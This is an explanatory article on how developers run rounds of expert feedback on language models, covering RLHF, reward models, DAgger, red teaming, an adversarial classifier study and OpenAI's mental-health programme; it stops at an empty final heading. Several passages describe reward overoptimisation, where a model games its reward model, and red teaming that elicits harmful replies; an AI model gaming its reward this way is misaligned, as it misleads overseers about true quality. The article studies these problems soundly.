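# Rounds of expert feedback during AI model development: how many are useful and what each should target

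## What happens in one round of expert feedback

Before releasing a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, developers commonly ask expert reviewers to judge, correct or try to break its outputs. These reviewers have professional knowledge of the subject or special training in it. The model's general training does not by itself make it a sound adviser on subjects such as medicines or contracts, where a plausible answer can be badly wrong. So developers turn the faults that reviewers find into training material, train the model again, and test it again. One full cycle of review, retraining and testing is called a round.

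Most published research concerns a broader procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the feedback often comes from hired contractors rather than specialists. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides one iteration into three steps: collect preferences between pairs of answers, train a scoring model on those preferences, and optimise the language model against the scores. A round of expert feedback uses the same process, but somebody must also work out what the corrections have in common and check afterwards that the fix held.

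### An invented case

Suppose a developer is preparing a model that answers questions about over-the-counter medicines. The developer gives four pharmacists 300 of the model's answers to realistic questions. The pharmacists mark 45 as faulty and note for each what a good answer would have contained.

The 45 corrections are not much use until the developer sorts them. In 18 of them, the question was about a child and the model gave the adult dose. Another 11 involve people who already take a second product with the same active ingredient. The other 16 don't share a pattern. The two large groups are failure patterns, meaning groups of errors that share a describable cause or situation, so that one set of training examples can address each group. The developer records both patterns in a list called a taxonomy, with a definition and examples of wanted and unwanted answers for each.

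Next, the pharmacists write training data for the first pattern, consisting of 200 new questions about children, each with a good answer. For some of these questions, the developer also keeps the model's own faulty answer as the worse of the two. The pharmacists also write a contrast set, which contains minimally changed versions of an example that have a different correct answer. For instance, "My son is 7" becomes "my son is 27", which makes the adult dose correct. Without such cases, the model could easily learn to hesitate whenever a question mentions somebody's son. The developer keeps 50 further questions out of training as a held-out test set, to check whether the fix works beyond the training examples.

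After retraining, the model gives a child the adult dose in 4 of the 50 held-out cases, down from 20. But when the developer reruns the original 300 questions, the model now asks several adults for their age when they have just stated it. These are regressions, because the old model answered the same questions correctly. The developer adds them to the problems for the next round, along with the second pattern and whatever remains of the first.

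The pharmacists here read answers to ordinary questions, but some faults appear only when someone looks for them. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model misbehave in order to find and fix failures. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers did this at the AI company Anthropic. At every turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, so the conversation grew steadily worse. This explored bad behaviour thoroughly, but Bai and colleagues thought it was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour, because the data held few examples of what the model should have done. An expert who makes a model misbehave therefore also has to supply a better answer, or find someone who can.

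### From judgements to a changed model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The most direct way to put an expert's correction into the weights is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example answers it should imitate. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI started this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts (the texts a model receives) with human-written answers. Further training then produced the models called InstructGPT.

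Good answers for a model to imitate are expensive to write. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) also points out that a model trained only on good answers gets no signal about which ones to avoid. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. Reviewers can produce these quickly. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

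Even so, no team of people can judge every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore train a reward model on the preference pairs, to score answers in place of a human. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model R gives answers A and B to the same prompt the scores R(A) and R(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

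Suppose the reward model scores a careful answer about a child's dose at 1.5 and a careless one at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a reviewer will choose the careful answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

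Training starts from the reviewers' known choices and adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula makes those choices probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the reviewer's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the pharmacist picked the careful answer and 1.31 if the pharmacist picked the careless one, so a surprising judgement changes the scores more. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by hand, at the average score of the human-written answers.

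Christiano and colleagues assumed that a reviewer answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make errors when the right choice is obvious. This assumption lowers the 73% above to about 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however wide the gap in scores.

The last step uses the reward model to change the language model. The model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If this ran unchecked, the language model would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and for a prompt x and an answer y the training maximises, on average,

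R(x, y) − β · log [ π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ]

Here π_new(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and π_start(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before this step began. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If an answer has become 100 times more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 its score drops by 0.46. The developer chooses β, and a smaller value lets the model move further from its starting point to raise its score.

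The penalty limits overoptimisation but doesn't rule it out. Overoptimisation means training so hard against a reward model that its scores rise while true quality falls. In the invented case, the pharmacists may have preferred answers that included a warning. A model that took this preference too far would put six warnings before the dose, and the reward model would score that answer highly even though a pharmacist would not.

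Some developers skip some of these steps. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method that optimises the same penalised objective by training the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Weights, prompts and revisions within a conversation

The developer in the example could have edited the model's system prompt, which is cheaper than retraining. Many deployed models receive a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes the user's words. The developer could have added a line telling the model that when the patient is a child, it should ask for the child's weight before giving a dose. Lambert (2025) mentions in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers use system prompts to "patch behaviors" in this way. A prompt-only round keeps the expert review and the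 retest but replaces the retraining with an edit. The edit takes effect at once, and the developer can undo it just as fast.

Ouyang and colleagues compared prompting with training on GPT-3. Two of the researchers competed for an hour each to find the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. The winning text helped a good deal, but training helped more. Contractors preferred the trained 175-billion-parameter model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with example-filled prompting 71% of the time. But GPT-3 dates from 2020 and had no prior training in following instructions, so a prompt edit to a current model may well do better. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a long prompt also uses up part of the limited text a model can take in at once. They describe a remedy called context distillation, in which developers train a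 model to answer without the prompt as it previously answered with it.

A model revising its own answer within one conversation is different from either kind of round, because the weights and the system prompt stay the same. If a parent replies that the patient is six, the model may correct the dose, but the next parent may get the adult dose again. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, draws a similar distinction between feedback that developers use for training and feedback that acts only while the model is producing text. Research on models that repeatedly refine their own answers therefore has little bearing on how many rounds of expert review a developer needs, although researchers use the word "iterations" for both.

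### From video clips to rubrics

The method began with simple judgements by non-experts. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which was better. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text and included a version that kept collecting judgements and periodically retrained the reward model. By 2022 and 2023, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the process every week. Lambert reports that by 2026 the training of leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude involves many rounds.

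The biggest change since then is in who does the judging. According to Lambert, models now write most of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, while people are still needed to establish what is correct and to handle tasks at the edge of what models can do. Much of the experts' knowledge now enters through rubrics, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as structured sets of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. A pharmacist might write the criterion "states that the dose depends on the child's weight", and an AI grader then checks thousands of answers against it.

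*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small trial of the idea. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on prompts that each had about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts, and the number of validation answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. The AI grading cost about $12. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and fact, which a pharmacist would care about most, stayed unmet. *Rubricon* (2026) also uses AI to generate the training rubrics, but its final test on 500 held-out health prompts still scores the model against rubrics that experts wrote.

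Even with cheaper grading, a developer has to decide how many rounds are worth running and what each should target. Chaudhari and colleagues call the repeated cycle effective but expensive and slow, and each retraining can break something that worked. The developer also has to consider whether any number of rounds is enough before release, because pre-deployment review, meaning all expert testing and feedback before a model reaches its users, relies on reviewers standing in for people they have never met. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem with their own data, since their contractors had not written most of the prompts they judged and could only guess what the people who wrote them had wanted.

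## Why feedback collected once goes out of date

Expert feedback describes the errors of the model the experts reviewed, and retraining produces a model with different errors. In the invented case, the pharmacists' notes describe a model that the developer then replaced. The new model asks adults for an age they have just given, and the notes don't cover this error because the old model didn't make it.

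Some feedback stays useful after retraining, such as a good answer that a pharmacist wrote out in full. Findings about where the model fails go out of date, and so do comparisons between answers that the new model would no longer write.

### How small errors compound

The mathematics of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a program trained to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Training on more of the human's laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show the program how to recover from its own mistakes.

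Suppose a task has T steps, and the program picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert would meet. One wrong action can take the program somewhere its training data never covered, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. If J is the expected total cost of the task, and each step costs at most 1, then

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

For 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the program can make up to 20² × 0.01 = 4 extra mistakes on average. That bound is loose by a constant factor, since the average is about 2 if the first mistake spoils every step after it. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, the program would average only 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. At 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, and the average without knock-on mistakes is 1.

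Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round, the program trains on the expert's own demonstrations. Then the program performs the task itself, and the expert states the right action for every situation it reached. The developer adds these corrections to all the earlier data, retrains on the whole collection, and repeats. The data gradually comes to cover the situations that the program gets itself into. If ε is now the error rate in those situations, the bound becomes

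J(program) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, and u = 1 gives the 0.2 above. When a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. The full guarantee for DAgger also includes a term that shrinks with further rounds, so the figures of 4 and 0.2 compare how errors grow rather than predict how many will occur.

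The guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, the number of steps, even with unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number grows as T² log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For 20 steps, that means roughly 20 rounds with unlimited data, or about 1,200 with a few runs per round and δ at 5%, both up to a constant factor. Far fewer rounds were enough in practice. A lap of the kart track involved about 1,000 steering decisions, yet the program almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15.

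Several assumptions behind the guarantee fail for chat models. The proof requires a strongly convex training loss, one shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest point, and large neural networks don't have one. It also requires an expert's label for every situation the program visits, but the pharmacists see only a sample of answers. And u is small only if mistakes can be corrected, which is doubtful if a parent has given the dose.

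The bounds also depend on what counts as a step. If a step is one turn and each user asks only one question, T is 1 and the two bounds are the same, so errors don't compound from turn to turn. They can still compound within an answer, because each word depends on the words before it. DAgger therefore explains why experts should review the model's own behaviour, especially in long conversations, but not how many rounds a developer should run.

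### Long tasks for language models

The theory fits best where a language model acts as an agent, taking many actions in a row. Coding agents can take up to 80 turns to fix one bug, according to Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They had a weaker model start each task and a stronger one take over after a random number of turns, up to 30. In one run, the weaker model spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug before the stronger model found and fixed it. The researchers then trained the weaker model only on the stronger model's part of each successful run. The trained model fixed 13% to 14% more bugs, in relative terms, than when it was trained on runs the stronger model had done from the start.

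Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the full DAgger guarantee does not carry over, because the weaker model no longer creates the situations that follow the handover. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original algorithm. The two models took turns at random within a task, with the weaker one acting more often as training went on, and the stronger one supplied the right action at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software issues, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 27.3% of tasks, compared with 22.9% after training on the stronger model's runs alone. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%.

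Li and colleagues also measured the drift directly by letting the smaller model work on 100 tasks and calculating its KL divergence from the stronger model in the situations it reached. When the smaller model was trained only on the stronger model's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, even though the training data was still growing. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. In both of these experiments the "expert" was another model, which can label every turn more cheaply than any panel of pharmacists could.

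### Reward models age too

A reward model has a related problem even when each conversation is a single question and answer. It is trained on pairs of answers that the old language model wrote, and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that those answers mostly deserve low scores. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, which are rare in that data. As Wolf and colleagues explain, the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything it was trained on.

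Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against the first reward model and used the second as a check. The two models' scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave clearly higher scores than the second because the language model had begun to overoptimise against it.

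A reward model can badly misjudge unfamiliar text. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a reward model compared two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. It strongly preferred a fluent answer with subtle factual errors to one that admitted to not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written both answers by hand, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have failed because it had trained only on answers from models.

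Fresh feedback can't solve the whole problem, because good answers are also harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model, which was trained on data from every stage of the project, correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices for 74% of pairs from the earliest model but only 67% of pairs from the latest models.

### Fresh feedback against static feedback

Bai and colleagues collected feedback in three stages. The first used a model without preference training. In the second, a reward model picked the best of several answers, usually 16, before the crowdworker saw it. The third used models retrained roughly every week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly process, but those models were also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings.

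The researchers trained two models with identical settings, one on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and the other on the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence that later feedback is more useful than the same amount of early feedback. It is weaker evidence about retraining itself, because a third of the second model's data came from the second stage, where the researchers had filtered answers without retraining the model. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which would have favoured the later data.

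More recent studies use automatic judges instead of people, which makes it practical to test many variants. They compare offline training, where all the preference pairs exist before training begins, with online training, where the model keeps writing new answers to be judged. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also tested versions in between, which updated the model that wrote the answers only every so many training steps. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation. The scores below are for Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval, which measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers.

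| Training | Math500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval (% preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Refresh every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Refresh every step | 58.7 | 62.8 |

Expert review can only be periodic, and a panel working in a handful of rounds is much closer to offline training, where feedback is collected once. Refreshing only every 100 steps did as well as any other schedule on the mathematics problems, at 58.9%, but proved unstable in the general chat training. That training ran for up to 1,500 steps, so refreshing every 10 steps means as many as 150 batches of new answers.

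Fresh answers are also of limited use if the same reward model keeps judging them. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that offline training gained about 0.6 over the baseline while online training stayed within 0.2 of it. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model keeps adapting to a fixed reward model and amplifies that reward model's biases. Lanchantin and colleagues also used a fixed reward model for their chat training. Their results improved, but the answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. In a round of expert feedback, people judge the new answers and the developer can use their judgments to update the reward model, so these experiments may understate how much a round can help.

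### Three rounds of attacks on a classifier

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tracked how errors changed from round to round. They first trained a program, called a classifier, to label messages as offensive or safe, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. In each of three rounds, crowdworkers wrote 1,000 offensive messages that the classifier marked as safe. The researchers then retrained it on the Wikipedia comments and all the crowdworkers' messages collected so far.

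The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages on held-out test sets. F1 combines the share of offensive messages the classifier catches with the share of its flagged messages that are offensive. A perfect score is 100.

| Test set | Original classifier | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Round 1 attacks | 0.0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
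| Round 2 attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |

Each retrained classifier scored 0.0 on the next round's attacks, and its successor then scored between 60 and 64 on them. Dinan and colleagues describe the zeros as "by design", because a message counted only if both the original classifier and the latest one had marked it as safe. Both therefore had to score 0.0 on that round, however good they were.

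The crowdworkers' success rate is a better measure of progress. The share of their messages that got past the classifier fell from 74% in round 1 to 31% in round 2 and 18% in round 3. The type of attack also changed. Over the three rounds, the share containing profanity fell from 2.6% to 1.2%, while the share containing the word "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8%.

The 32.1 in the last row shows that the classifier from round 1, which workers in round 3 did not have to beat, caught some of the messages that its successor missed. Retraining had fixed some errors and introduced others. The score on the original Wikipedia test also fell, from 83.3 to 78.0, mainly because of false alarms. The share of alarms that were correct dropped from 85% to 71%, although the classifier caught slightly more of the offensive comments than before.

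Collecting more ordinary data did not have the same effect. Dinan and colleagues trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who were not trying to fool a model. It scored 41.8 on the three rounds of attacks combined, against 67.6 for the classifier trained on attacks. The gap is wide, though the test favours the attack-trained classifier because its training messages came from the same rounds.

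Many of the failures came back when the setting changed. When the researchers asked workers to write offensive replies within a conversation, 77% of the messages got past the classifier from round 3. One worker answered someone who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is insulting only as a reply. The feedback on single messages hadn't covered this. A developer could face the same problem without retraining the model if users start using it in a new way.

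### When one large batch is enough

Old feedback stays useful as long as it covers what the retrained model does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* compared collecting a single batch of judgements with continuing to collect them, on two kinds of task. For summaries, people preferred the model trained with continuing feedback 71% of the time, and the model trained on a single batch often wrote inaccurate summaries. For continuing a text in a given style, the single batch worked about as well, possibly because a model needs very little data to learn a style.

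Ross and colleagues found a similarly small benefit in handwriting recognition, where their program read a word one letter at a time and used each guess to help with the next. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised it only to 85.5%. Each guess affected only a small part of the program's next input, so a mistake didn't make that input very different from the training data.

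When a model is still weak, a broad first batch can improve it more than fresh data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either a fixed set of answers from elsewhere or the model's own new answers, with the same automatic judge for both. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from its own answers and 3.1 from the fixed set. Zephyr, which started from a much lower score, gained 5.6 from its own answers and 12.7 from the fixed set. The smallest model, Phi-2, got slightly worse when it trained first on its own answers.

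Sun and colleagues think that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits from high-quality ones close to its own writing. This fits a limit described in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), which is that online preference training depends on what the model produces. If none of a model's answers about a child's dose is good, ranking them won't supply the right one.

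The order of the data also mattered for Zephyr. After a first stage on the fixed set, a second stage on the same kind of data added 3.0 points, while a second stage on the model's own new answers added 12.5. For a developer with a weak model and a limited budget for experts, this favours using the first round for broad coverage and saving some of the experts' time for the retrained model's answers.

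## Who reviews the model, what they are shown, and how far they agree

Reviewers can only report faults that they recognise in the answers they see. So before each round, the developer has to decide who will review, which answers they will read and what they will do with those answers.

Trained lay reviewers cost less than pharmacists and can judge whether an answer is clear, polite and relevant. They would probably miss a wrong dose for a six-year-old, because a sentence with the wrong dose reads just as well as one with the right dose. But a pharmacist may not notice that a tired parent would misread the answer.

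A random sample of real conversations shows how often each fault occurs in ordinary use, but it contains few rare faults. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 10,000 random messages would include about one such message. Developers can find more faults per hour of expert time by sampling situations where they expect trouble or by red teaming, but neither method shows how often faults occur in ordinary use.

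The reviewers' task also affects what the developer learns. Ratings are quick and easy to compare between versions, but a score of 2 out of 5 doesn't show what was wrong. Reviewers can explain the fault in a comment. Rewriting the answer takes longer but also gives the developer something to train the model on. Experts who explore the model freely may find faults that nobody thought to test for, but their sessions are hard to compare because each expert asks different questions.

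To check whether a new version is better, a developer can show reviewers the old and new answers to the same question in random order and without labels. Reviewers who know which answer is new may rate it higher because they expect an improvement.

### OpenAI's 2025 mental-health programme

OpenAI combined several of these methods in 2025, when it retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It describes five steps. The company first mapped the types of potential harm, then measured them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts in mental health and safety reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrained the model and changed the product, such as by expanding access to crisis hotlines. Finally, it measured the results and repeated the work where needed.

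As part of this process, OpenAI wrote taxonomies of sensitive conversations. The one on emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from signs that someone is becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. OpenAI started with a list of possible harms and asked experts to check it, whereas the developer in the invented case worked from the pharmacists' corrections.

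More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of different models and advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers to compare the new GPT-5 with earlier models. The table shows their results beside OpenAI's automated scores, which are the share of answers that complied with the taxonomies.

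| Area | Fall in undesired answers against GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Answers reviewed | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 677 | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 | 50% | 97% |

The two sets of results are not comparable. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the automated tests compared it with the GPT-5 of two months earlier. The clinicians' results are also reported as relative falls, and OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rates, so a fall of 39% could mean that undesired answers went from 50% to 30.5%, or from 10% to 6.1%. The automated results are given as rates. Non-compliant answers fell from 73% to 8% in the first area, a relative fall of 89%, and the falls in the other two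 areas were 61% and 94%. These falls are larger than those the clinicians found, but the starting model, the test cases and the judge were all different.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company also deliberately built its new tests on emotional reliance and mental health around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. This choice lowers the older models' scores. Some of their failures will have been due to chance, so a new model would probably score higher on the same cases even if it were no better.

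OpenAI also wrote the taxonomies, used them to train the model and then scored the model against them, so its scores aren't an independent check. The clinicians' ratings are a better check because they applied their own judgement, although they came from the same network that wrote the ideal answers. OpenAI estimates that non-compliant answers in real use fell by 65% in the first two areas and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but these figures also depend on its taxonomies. OpenAI doesn't report how many rounds it ran, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than this programme, so we can't tell from the results how much the expert feedback contributed.

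### Follow-ups in 2026

A request may look ordinary until a reviewer reads it alongside earlier signs of distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry such signs over from one conversation to another. Mental health experts advised on when the system should write a summary, how much earlier context matters and how long the model should take it into account. In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents an open test that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. It covers emergencies as well as matters such as everyday stress and difficult relationships.

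In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an outside evaluation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from several developers. Over 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours it measured, and automated judges scored the conversations. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models still sometimes helped with creative writing when details suggested that it concerned the user's own suicide. This is good evidence that models have improved, but models from several companies did so, so the improvement can't be credited to OpenAI's programme in particular.

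### What a second and third reviewer add

OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Take 74% as the rate at which two clinicians agree. Suppose that every answer has one correct verdict and that each clinician independently finds it with probability p. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.74

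This gives a p of about 0.85, so a single clinician's label would be wrong about 15% of the time. If three clinicians vote, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.94

A vote of three clinicians lowers the error rate to about 6%, and a vote of five would lower it to about 3%. For 1,000 answers, a vote of three means about 90 fewer wrong labels but takes 2,000 extra judgements. The developer can get the same result with fewer judgements by calling in the third clinician only when the first two disagree, which happens for 26% of answers. The total is then about 2,260 judgements instead of 3,000.

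All of this assumes that every disagreement is somebody's mistake. But the agreement rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 85% of clinicians held one standard while 15% held another that led to the opposite verdict. A larger panel would then make it more certain that the labels follow the more common standard, but would not show that this standard is right. A panel hired elsewhere might produce the opposite labels.

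Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges often agreed merely because they gave nearly everything the same label, such as "safe". The same can happen with people. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. To check its automated grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met some of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, most of which had two reviewers. But they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures needed to correct for chance agreement in its mental-health programme.

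### When experts hold different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, investigated why psychiatrists disagree. Three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales for 90 minutes, then rated 360 answers that four models gave to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored eight qualities, including empathy and correctness, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each answer. Only about 27% of the variation in a single psychiatrist's scores reflected differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised this to about 53%.

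One of the eight qualities was how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that they gave high scores only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This second psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which represents neither psychiatrist's view. If the three psychiatrists voted on whether such answers were acceptable, the third would decide, so the label would depend on whom the developer happened to hire.

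Disagreement was greatest for answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of about 0.60 points, and smallest for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, at 0.46. The study is small, and each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so it can't show whether they would repeat their own ratings. The harm ratings are hard to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score for every quality but later treats higher harm scores as indicating more harm. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness.

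By contrast, differences in strictness between physicians were a minor problem in the much larger HealthBench dataset. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in whether a criterion was met. This may be because the physicians judged whether an answer met a specific criterion, which leaves less room for a reviewer's general philosophy than scoring empathy does. Still, 81.8% of the variation came from neither the physician nor the criterion, and some of it may reflect disagreement about particular cases.

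Developers can remove some disagreement by improving the questions, but most of it would remain. If a question doesn't give a child's weight, for example, two pharmacists may assume different weights. The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But Borgohain and Mariathas found that these flaws in the questions explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

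Discussion among the experts may not resolve the remaining disagreement. Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussions would lead experts to conform instead of judging independently. They suggest that experts state their approach before rating, and that developers keep the ratings from each approach separate. They also suggest that the model act more cautiously, or pass the case to a person, when experts strongly disagree. A developer still has to choose the model's default behaviour. Writing that choice into the taxonomy and asking reviewers to apply it should raise agreement, but the labels will then reflect the developer's policy as well as the experts' opinions.

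### Experts, crowdworkers and AI judges

Crowdworkers are a poor substitute for experts when their judgements differ from the experts'. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one AI judge with two groups of people who had rated the same article summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers' (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that had written the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article. A developer checking whether a new model is better than the old one would learn little from the crowdworkers' ratings.

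*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two AI judges agreed with experts more closely than crowdworkers did on coherence, consistency and relevance. The exception was fluency, on which both the AI judges and the crowdworkers did worse than chance.

AI judges have done less well on the subjects where developers most need clinicians. *CounselBench* (2025), a test developed with 100 mental health professionals, found that AI judges systematically overrated answers and overlooked safety concerns that the professionals raised. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four AI judges with experts across 70,000 ratings. The judges gave inflated scores, and they were reliable on guidance and informativeness but less so on empathy and safety.

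Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same errors. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) examined the AI judge that agreed best with experts on average. When it compared pairs of replies to hate speech, its agreement was 0.39 with 11 other models and 0.11 with the experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

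An AI judge can also look better than it is when compared with experts who disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when people disagree, pooling their ratings into a single label often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass them. HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but that is a modest standard because physicians disagree so often.

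### When experts can no longer improve the answer

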